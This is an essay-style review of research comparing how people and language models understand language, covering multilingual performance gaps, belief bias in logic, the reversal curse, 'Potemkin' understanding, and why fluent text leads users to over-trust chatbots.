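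Chatbots' values shift between languages much as people's do, but the causes are probably different. A model might rate premarital sex as less acceptable in Arabic than in English, just as a native Spanish speaker might push the man off the footbridge in English but not in Spanish. The human effect depends on which language a person learned first and how much feeling it carries. A model learns its languages together, and nobody has shown that it has feelings that a weaker language could dull.

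Memory offers a closer parallel. In *Language-Dependent Recall of Autobiographical Memories*, Marian and Neisser (2000) interviewed students who had moved from Russia to the United States, in two experiments with about twenty people each. They gave the students cue words and asked what events came to mind. The students recalled more events from the Russian-speaking part of their lives when interviewed in Russian, and more from the English-speaking part when interviewed in English. GPT-3.5 showed a faintly similar pattern, as it was slightly more accurate about Dutch writers in Dutch. But the students reported only what came to mind, so they may have been able to remember events they didn't mention.

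Bilingual people can recall some facts better in the language in which they learned them. In *Language and Number*, Spelke and Tsivkin (2001) taught Russian-English bilingual students new facts in one of their languages and tested them in both. The students retrieved exact numbers more effectively in the language in which they had learned them, but retrieved facts that didn't involve numbers equally well in either. In *Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingual Learning*, however, Marian and Fausey (2006) found that language also affected memory for other material. Spanish-English bilinguals remembered information from short lectures better when the questions were in the same language as the lecture.

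So bilingual people can fail to recall a fact when they change language, especially if it is a number or something they learned recently. This makes GPT-3.5's trouble with German sums seem less alien, although a person who could read German number words would be more likely to add slowly than to get half the answers wrong. None of these studies suggests that a fluent bilingual who has long known the capital of Morocco would name another city in her other language.

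We still lack a human comparison for less familiar facts. GPT-3.5 was less consistent about company headquarters when Ohmer and colleagues translated the questions. To find out whether that is unusual, researchers would have to ask fluent bilinguals about the same companies in both languages, with enough time in between for them to forget their first answers.

### The same comprehension questions for people and models

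Testing people and models on the same questions avoids much of this guesswork. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023), Dentella, Günther and colleagues gave 400 people and seven models short puzzles about who did what to whom. In one, they read that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and had to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. The researchers asked each question three times to see whether the answer changed.

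The seven models as a group did no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 83 per cent of the time, and the next best, Falcon and Llama 2, were right 66 per cent of the time. People were right about 90 per cent of the time and rarely changed their answers. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models made "distinctly non-human errors", perhaps because the models had no mechanism for combining grammar and meaning. They also argued that even the best model was worse than the best people, since 51 participants made no mistakes. That comparison favours people, because the best of 400 will look better than the best of seven even if the two groups are equally able.

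Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the same puzzles to 120 more people in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*. Half could look back at the statement while answering, and they were right 85.2 per cent of the time. The other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared, and they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. GPT-4 and Falcon did better than the second group, but the first group did better than all the models the original study had tested. Rakshit and colleagues think the second condition is closer to ordinary comprehension, which may be true, but the first group is the fairer comparison because a model can consult the whole text as it answers.

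Two newer models that reason before they answer, OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-5, got every puzzle right. The puzzles appeared in a journal in 2024, so GPT-5's training data may have included them. But the perfect scores make it hard to argue that language models are inherently unable to combine grammar and meaning. Even Llama 2, one of the models originally tested, gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one on every puzzle, which suggests that the original test understated its ability.

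Forty per cent of the puzzles in Rakshit and colleagues' study were about actions that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. One example is whether anyone kissed Mary, given that Mary kissed Alice. The expected answer was no, because strictly this doesn't follow from the statement. People made more mistakes on these puzzles than on the others, and so did Bard and Gemini, the weakest models. Llama 2 was also less certain about them. People and models therefore made at least some of their errors on the same kind of puzzle, as one would expect if both were drawing the reasonable inference that the action was returned.

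The scoring had problems too. Rakshit and colleagues asked 350 people to check the models' 840 longer replies. In 245 cases, at least four in five of those who judged a reply disagreed with the original scoring. They accepted 191 replies that had been marked as errors and rejected 54 that had been marked as correct. If they were right, the models' accuracy on the longer replies would rise by about 16 percentage points.

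Dentella and colleagues had criticised models for misjudging the grammar of several difficult sentences. Rakshit and colleagues found that people's ratings disagreed with the official verdict on six of seven such sentences, and that GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60. This comparison is less convincing than the others because, with only seven sentences, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The human ratings still show that the official verdict poorly described how people judge sentences.

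### The same questions in twelve languages

The English results don't show whether models understand such puzzles equally well in every language. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) had linguists adapt the puzzles into 11 more languages. For each language, they tested 40 native speakers and ran GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 40 times each. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers in half of the languages.

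| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Chinese | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

People scored between 94 and 98 per cent in all 12 languages, while the models' scores ranged from 94 per cent down to about chance. People did best in Japanese, where all three models did worst, so the Japanese puzzles can't simply have been harder. No model did best in English. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that how software splits text into tokens may suit Spanish and Italian better, though they didn't test this.

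Moskvina and colleagues report higher scores for people than the 85 per cent that Rakshit and colleagues found in English. This may be partly because Moskvina's team replaced participants who failed attention checks. They also report estimates for a typical person and puzzle, which tend to be higher than a plain average when most answers are right. Neither practice could explain a gap of about 40 points in Japanese.

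The models' mistakes weren't random either. Moskvina and colleagues asked each question three times and counted the answers as stable if all three were right or all three were wrong. Grok-3 was more stable than people in nine languages and DeepSeek-V3 in seven. People had lapses of attention, whereas these models tended to repeat the same mistake. High stability with accuracy near chance might mean that a model usually gave the same answer whatever the question. If "no" was right for half the Japanese puzzles, a model that always answered "no" would score 50 per cent with perfect stability. Counting the yes and no answers in each language would show whether this happened.

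Since people and models answered the same puzzles, this is some of the best evidence that language affects models in a way that it doesn't affect native speakers. But each person answered only in their own language, while each model answered in all 12. An English speaker who had studied Japanese for a few years might also do much worse in Japanese. The study shows that the models were not equivalent to 12 native speakers, which is a demanding standard, but it doesn't show that they differed from one person who spoke 12 languages unevenly.

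All three models also had to reply with one word, without writing out any reasoning. Moskvina and colleagues chose this format because it had helped the models in the English study. It may hurt performance in a language that a model handles less well, where working through the sentence could help most. The reasoning models that solved every English puzzle weren't tested on the Japanese ones in this study, so the gap may be smaller in newer systems.

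### When belief interferes with logic

Logic problems allow a more detailed comparison, because psychologists have spent decades recording how people get them wrong. People are more likely to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion follows, which psychologists call a content effect. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new problems so that models couldn't have memorised the answers, and gave the problems to people and to models including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

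One task used syllogisms, in which two statements are supposed to lead to a third. For example, all students read, and some people who read also write essays, but it doesn't follow that some students write essays. Both people and models tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. They also tended to find the same individual problems hard, even after Lampinen and colleagues controlled for believability. The models were usually more confident on problems that people answered quickly.

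The similarity was weaker in the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break it. People often choose D and 3, the two cards the rule mentions. They do better when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol. Most of the models also did better with realistic rules.

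Overall, though, the models were more accurate than the people and made different mistakes. They were less likely to choose the two cards that the rule mentioned and more likely to choose a card such as F, which can't break the rule. Lampinen and colleagues caution that this partly depended on how they scored the models. With another scoring method, the models' mistakes were closer to the human ones in some cases. The two sets of results show why a similar overall score, or even a similar bias, doesn't establish that two systems go wrong in the same way.

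Those models are old, but the bias has persisted in more recent ones. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on syllogisms and measured the content effect as

CE = ½ [(*A*(valid, believable) − *A*(valid, unbelievable)) + (*A*(invalid, unbelievable) − *A*(invalid, believable))],

where *A* is the model's accuracy on each kind of problem. A score of 0 means that belief makes no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model judges by belief alone. Qwen2.5-32B got every valid argument with a believable conclusion right but only 61 per cent of those with an unbelievable one. Its overall content effect was 0.348. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the figure fell to 0.096. In Qwen3-14B, a newer model, it fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

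People also improve when they take longer. In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, the slowest 15 per cent of participants did better than chance on realistic versions of the card task, while most others did not. Psychologists often explain this by distinguishing fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. One could use the same terms for a model that answers at once or reasons first, but this wouldn't show that models and people work alike.

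Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in the models' hidden states. They took the average hidden state for arguments a model had judged valid and subtracted the average for those it had judged invalid. The difference gave them a pattern for validity, and they found one for plausibility in the same way. The two patterns were similar, with an average cosine of 0.53 to 0.64, whereas the validity pattern had little in common with patterns for unrelated judgements. Adding the plausibility pattern to a hidden state could make the model judge an invalid argument valid. The content effect was stronger in models whose two patterns were more alike.

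This explains the models' error, but nobody has an equally detailed explanation for people. The human brain may have the same overlap, or people may reach the same bias by another route. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up the bias by copying bad arguments that people wrote, or by learning, as people do, that believable conclusions are usually true. Either way, the comparison supports the claim that models and people behave alike, but it doesn't settle whether the same internal process is responsible.

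### The reversal curse

Some model errors are hard to explain without referring to how models learn. A person who learns that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer can normally say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, but language models often couldn't. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024), who named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*, found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

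*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the problem more carefully. Suppose a model learns a fact *A R B* in training, where *R* is a relation such as "has as a mother". The reversed fact is *B R*⁻¹ *A*, where *R*⁻¹ is the inverse relation, "has as a child". The model has the curse if it can't answer questions about the reversed fact. The relation must be inverted as well as the names swapped, because "a dog is an animal" doesn't imply that an animal is a dog, and a model would be right not to draw that conclusion.

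People also find some things harder in reverse, such as reciting the alphabet. But most people recall the name "Tom Cruise" more easily than his mother's, so they should find the question about Pfeiffer's son easier than the question about Cruise's mother. The models did better on the question about his mother, presumably because the training text more often mentions Cruise first and then his mother, and the fame of his name didn't make up for that.

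The way models learn could produce this rule. Training a model to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is" does not train it to predict "Tom Cruise" after his mother's name. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. One block of that model's weights stores links from the first name to the second, and another stores the reverse links. If training includes only the forward facts, the second block stays at zero, so the model is no more likely to choose the right answer to a reversed question than any of the wrong ones.

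The trouble models have with reversing facts seems to come from the order of words in their training text, rather than from a failure to understand opposite relations (for example, that having a mother makes someone her child). *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled training data to separate the meaning of a relation from the order of the words. When the training text contained facts in both orders, the models did almost equally well in both directions. Models trained to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, instead of always predicting the next one, also have less trouble with reversal. *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution* (2025) describes earlier work in which developers reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text.

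GPT-4's failure to answer the question about Pfeiffer's son is better evidence about how the model stores what it knows than about what it doesn't know. The failure occurs where one-way learning predicts it, and where human difficulty would not. Under the robustness argument, the failure would mean that GPT-4 didn't know who Cruise's mother was, or didn't know what a mother is, but neither conclusion fits the evidence well. Researchers needed more than a single wrong answer to show this. They had to see that the model succeeded in one direction and failed in the other, and that changing the order of the training text removed the difference.

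It is unclear how much the curse affects the newest commercial chatbots. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) reports it in language models of every size, and the research from 2026 still treats it as a problem for models that predict text from left to right. But that research mostly uses controlled experiments, and a current chatbot may have seen far more facts in both orders or look up the answer on the web. Asking one about Mary Lee Pfeiffer would prove little, because so many articles about the reversal curse now name her son. A fair test would need new facts that appear in the model's training text in only one order.

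If a chatbot passed because it had seen every fact stated in both directions, its answers would look human, but its way of learning would not have changed. It might hold two separate associations, one from the son to the mother and one from the mother to the son, where a person would need to learn only one fact.

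## Why fluent text leads people to infer human-like understanding

If a chatbot correctly named a woman's son and then, when asked, the son's mother, a user would assume that it knew one fact about a family. That assumption would be safe with a person. People constantly make assumptions like this because someone who talks fluently and sensibly about a subject usually understands it.

### The step from speech to thought

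Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, call it a fallacy to infer good thinking from good language. The inference does work well as a rule of thumb when people judge other people.

Few people could talk sensibly about pensions for ten minutes without understanding them. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of people who understand pensions could do it, and 1 per cent of those who don't. By Bayes' rule, ten minutes of sensible talk multiplies the odds that a speaker understands pensions by 90, so even odds become 90 to 1. But developers train language models to produce text like that of people who understand pensions, so a model might talk sensibly about them whether or not it understands them. If a model without understanding would manage it half the time, the multiplier falls to 1.8, and our confidence rises only from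 50 to 64 per cent. The multiplier also depends on what the model writes, because good advice on an unusual case is harder to produce without understanding than a smooth summary.

Mahowald and colleagues separate two skills that conversation normally combines. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as the rule that the verb agrees with "dogs" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", even though the singular "bedroom" is nearer. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and some sense of what other people think.

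In the human brain, language and reasoning rely on different areas. The areas that respond when people read or hear sentences don't respond when they do arithmetic or follow a logical argument. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess, do sums and work out causes and effects.

These patients show that people can think without language, but the models are better evidence for the case the fallacy concerns, which is language without thought. Given the opening "The meaning of life is", GPT-2 produced "everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics", which is grammatical but makes little sense. According to Mahowald and colleagues, formal competence in English appeared in models of about that size and then levelled off near the human level, while functional competence improved less consistently.

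Mahowald and colleagues still considered models' functional competence patchy in 2024, but models have improved since then, and GPT-5 solved every one of Dentella and colleagues' comprehension puzzles. Mahowald and colleagues also accept that a model can learn a good deal of reasoning and knowledge from text. Their distinction between formal and functional competence explains how a model could write fluently without understanding, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular model does so.

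### Seeing a mind in the text

People may also see minds too readily for reasons unrelated to weighing evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews one evolutionary explanation. Mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator does little harm, but missing a real predator can be fatal, so erring on the side of seeing agents may have helped our ancestors survive. In a classic experiment, people who watched moving triangles and circles described chases, fights and escapes.

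Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a human-like mind in text that resembles the products of human thought but isn't sufficient evidence of such a mind. Ordinary pareidolia is seeing a face in a cloud. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a cloud's shape has nothing to do with faces, whereas a model's text depends on what people wrote and on whatever the network built to predict that writing. The impression of understanding could therefore be partly right, which Freire and colleagues allow for. As *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out, treating ChatGPT as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals is also a good way to predict its replies.

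Many people go further and attribute experiences to chatbots. When Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 US residents, most gave at least some chance that ChatGPT has subjective experience. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that people who knew AI systems better attributed more consciousness to them, so familiarity didn't seem to dispel the impression. But this may be because people who see a mind in ChatGPT are keener to use it.

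Experts seem more sceptical. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 3 per cent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, while 82 per cent rejected or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of AI systems with subjective experience existing was 1 per cent for 2024, 25 per cent for 2034 and 70 per cent for 2100. These figures don't show how far the public and the experts disagree, because someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent also attributes "some possibility" of experience to AI.

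Fluency is only part of what makes a model seem to understand as people do. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes a survey in which a model's expressions of emotion and reflections on itself had more effect on how conscious it seemed than its apparent knowledge did. The same cue made a model seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others.

In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming that Freire and colleagues describe, participants who attributed more knowledge and reasoning to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice, while those who attributed more emotion to it were slightly less likely to do so. These are correlations, so they can't show that either belief caused the behaviour, but they suggest that overestimating a model's competence is more likely to lead people to rely on it too much than believing it has feelings.

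Shaw and Nave tested people's reliance on AI in three experiments with 1,372 participants, which Freire and colleagues also describe. Participants could consult an AI assistant while answering reasoning questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. They did better when the assistant's advice was accurate, and worse than with no assistant when it was faulty. Consulting the assistant also made them more confident, even when it had led them to the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave didn't vary how human the assistant seemed, so fluent text may not have caused the reliance.

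### How researchers write about models

Researchers use human-like language too. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured it by hiding the word for the system in a sentence and having a small language model estimate which pronoun would fit:

*A* = log [*P*("he" or "she") / *P*("it")].

An abstract counted as anthropomorphic if *A* was above zero in at least one sentence. Among computer science papers that mentioned language models, the share with such abstracts rose from just over 40 per cent in January 2023 to 48 per cent in December 2024. One sentence is a low threshold, and a researcher who writes that a model "answers" a question may not think it has a mind. The figures measure how common the wording is, but not how many researchers it misleads.

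Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned with five assumptions that can lie behind the wording: that human-like methods are best for training models, that models need to reason about human values to be safe, that tests should measure models as they measure people, that human-like behaviour shows human-like intentions, and that talking to a model is like talking to a person. They want to keep these ideas, which have often been useful, but try alternatives as well. For example, developers usually split text into pieces that look natural to people, but a model that processes raw bytes may cope better with misspellings and treat languages more evenly.

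### From one right answer to the next

Assuming that a model is like a person can lead a user to rely on it too much in four steps:

1. She asks a question and gets a correct, well-written answer.
2. She credits the model with the ability that a person would need to give that answer.
3. She expects it to succeed on other questions that a person with that ability could answer.
4. She relies on its answers to those questions without checking them.

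The third step fails when abilities that go together in people don't go together in the model. A patient who gets sound advice in reply to a carefully typed message will expect the same advice when she makes typos, but in some of Gourabathina and colleagues' tests the advice changed. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites a study in which people could predict how a person would do on one task from how that person did on another, but made poor predictions about language models.

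*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied the third step directly. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. When people did generalise, their predictions were sometimes wrong. Llama 2 70B correctly identified which position a footballer was playing after several players had swapped places, but failed on an almost identical problem. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second one right.

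A more capable model can give worse results if its successes encourage people to use it for tasks it can't do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user might give the first model only arithmetic but trust the second with all three topics. If the topics come up equally often, the first model is right every time she uses it and the second only two-thirds of the time.

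They report that GPT-4 had this problem when mistakes were costly. They scored how well people's confidence matched each model's answers as

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *b* is the confidence that people would have in it, and *α* is how heavily wrong answers count. They then averaged the scores and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. With *α* = 1, GPT-4 scored highest of eight models, at 0.569. With *α* = 99, which suits a user who relies on a model only when at least 99 per cent sure, it scored lowest, at 0.379.

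But the best score at that setting was 0.392, for the small model Alpaca 7B. When *α* is so large, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about wrong answers, so people would have been a little over 60 per cent confident in the wrong answers of either model. The difference between them is too small to mean much, especially since the test used only 500 pairs of questions and the confidence figures came from a program trained to imitate the participants. Still, the result suggests that people would be considerably confident in wrong answers from all eight models.

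### Potemkin understanding

Exams for people also rely on generalizing from a few answers to many. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain when this works. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and they call the correct interpretation *f*\*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

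A keystone set is a minimal set of questions that a person could answer correctly only if they interpreted the concept correctly. A model has Potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it answers every keystone question correctly but still misinterprets the concept. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then failed to follow it, and seemed to recognise afterwards that its words didn't rhyme.

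Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They used defining a concept as the initial test of understanding, and the models did this correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When the models defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40 per cent of those that asked them to edit one.

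The models were wrong about 28 per cent of the time when judging whether an example fits the concept. The researchers report this as 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that blind guessing would score 1.

In another test, a model wrote either an example of a concept or something that wasn't one, then judged in a separate request whether the text was an example. The judgement conflicted with the first answer about 32 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and less than 2 per cent of the time for o3-mini, a reasoning model.

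An automated test covered a wider range of subjects. Models wrote and answered new questions on topics where they had already succeeded, then graded their own answers. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31 per cent of the time, which Mancoridis and colleagues double and report as a rate of 0.62. In one case, a model correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers were third cousins, then marked this wrong. The researchers consider 0.62 a lower bound on Potemkin understanding, because a model may also mark its wrong answers as correct. However, some mismatches may be slips, and 0.62 is a lower bound only if every mismatch is a failure to understand.

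Mancoridis and colleagues also didn't give people the same tasks, though they cite mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make. Plenty of people can define the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of persisting with something because of the time or money already spent on it, and still miss it in a stranger's story. Others can define a sonnet but write a bad one. The results show that a good definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use a concept, but not how much better a guide it would be for people.

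### Checked in English, used in Japanese

A housing charity that wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions might test it on 100 questions in English and find that 95 of the answers are correct. The staff might then offer it to Japanese-speaking tenants because it writes excellent Japanese. This would be reasonable if the chatbot were a bilingual adviser, because someone who knew the housing rules and spoke both languages well could explain the rules in either.

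But GPT-4o did much worse in Japanese than in English on Moskvina and colleagues' comprehension puzzles. The charity's staff can't read the Japanese answers, and the tenants may not know the housing rules. Both groups can see or hear that the Japanese is fluent, but fluency is very weak evidence that the advice is right.

The staff could learn more by having someone compare the chatbot's answers to the same 100 questions in both languages. If 80 pairs match, at most 20 of the 95 right answers changed, so at least 75 are right in Japanese too. This holds only for the questions they tested, and a tenant may phrase hers differently.

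People can also carry a bad impression from one language to another. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), people wrote advertisements in English and Spanish with optional help from a language model. Those who started with the Spanish model later relied less on the English one, while those who started in English used the model somewhat more in Spanish. Each group had at most 16 users, so these results are tentative. They suggest that a charity that first tried a chatbot in a language it handles poorly might also reject it for English, where it could have helped.

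### Dismissing a model after an odd mistake

Mahowald and colleagues describe a second fallacy, that a system that is bad at thinking must also be bad at language. It is the contrapositive of the first, that a system that is good at language must also be good at thinking, so the two are logically equivalent. Anyone who says fluent models may not understand therefore has to accept that a model's lapses of common sense don't show that its grasp of grammar is poor.

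A mistake can damage a model's reputation more than a success improves it. Using the program they had trained on people's judgements, Vafa and colleagues estimated that a wrong answer had a 46 per cent chance of changing someone's expectations about another question, compared with 32 per cent for a right answer. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people became reluctant to use a forecasting program after watching it make forecasts, even when they saw it beat a human forecaster.

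*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mistakes on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on an AI tool more than mistakes on hard tasks. In the study, 577 US adults watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

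The average bid fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 24 after three and 21 after five. Mistakes on easy diagrams lowered it by only about a cent more than mistakes on hard ones, which could be chance. Earlier studies had found that mistakes lowered people's estimates of a system's accuracy more when the task was described as easy. The easy and hard diagrams here were similar in kind, so a failure on an easy one may not have seemed very odd.

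The bids also suggest that people undervalued the better tool. For someone who doesn't mind risk, the best bid is 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success. If the tool performed as well as it did in the demonstration, the best bid would be 45 cents after one mistake and 25 cents after five. Participants bid far too little after one mistake and only slightly too little after five. Part of their caution may have been justified, because they had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams.

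When a model gets a question wrong that people find easy, similar questions are worth checking. But the mistake is weak evidence that the model will fail at everything people find harder, because what is difficult for a model may differ from what is difficult for people.

### Concluding that people think like language models

People can also draw inferences about themselves from language models. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) gives that name to the biased belief that human thinking works like a language model. He suggests that it could spread in two ways. People may see that a model's language resembles ours and assume they share its other features. They may also pick up its vocabulary, saying that someone who misremembers something "hallucinates" or that someone with an idea is "completing a pattern".

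Capraro accepts that people predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, so comparing them with models isn't always a mistake. It is a mistake when similar language is the only evidence for a similar mechanism. Anyone who raises this objection to claims that models think like people also has to apply it to claims that people think like models.

There is also direct evidence against the strong version of the belief, which is that all human thought consists of generating text. Some people with global aphasia, a severe loss of language, can still play chess. This leaves open whether some human thinking resembles what a model does, particularly in the parts of the brain that process language.

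Capraro worries that teachers might treat a fluent answer as proof of learning, or that doctors might pay attention to what patients say and miss how ill they look. He presents these as hypotheses and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a finding that exposure to language models changes how people see their own minds and which qualities they consider uniquely human. This is related, but people could change their minds about which qualities those are without concluding that they think like a chatbot.

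### What safeguards have achieved

The simplest safeguard is to tell people they are talking to a machine. The EU's AI Act requires this unless it is obvious, and New York requires companion chatbots to repeat the notice every three hours during continued use. These notices can keep people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, but someone who knows ChatGPT is a program can still overestimate what it understands. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, people kept attributing minds to artificial systems even after researchers had told them what the systems were.

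In the experiments that Freire and colleagues review, changing how a chatbot talks only sometimes made it seem more human. In one, a chatbot with a human name and an informal style seemed more human than a machine-like version, but the experiment changed several features at once, so it couldn't show which mattered. In another, replacing "the system" with "I" didn't make a chatbot seem more human overall. Expressions of empathy made a chatbot seem more human when it was introduced as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name.

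Teaching people how conversational AI works can also have unexpected effects. One course improved school students' understanding of several topics. But in a related study, students who spent a week programming Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, came to see it as more intelligent and felt closer to it. They did not come to see it as significantly less human. Some may have had good reason to think more highly of Alexa after learning what it could do.

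Most of these experiments measured how human a system seemed, not whether people knew when to trust it. If trust depends more on perceived intelligence than on perceived feelings, as Colombatto and colleagues' results suggest, people might still trust a chatbot too much even if it stopped saying "I feel". A better test would apply a safeguard and then measure, as Vafa and colleagues did, whether people could predict which questions the model would get wrong.

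Anthis and colleagues point out that people rely on a calculator without hesitation, even though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. They suggest that people might be equally comfortable with a language model whose pattern of mistakes was strange but easy to learn, though they haven't yet tested this.
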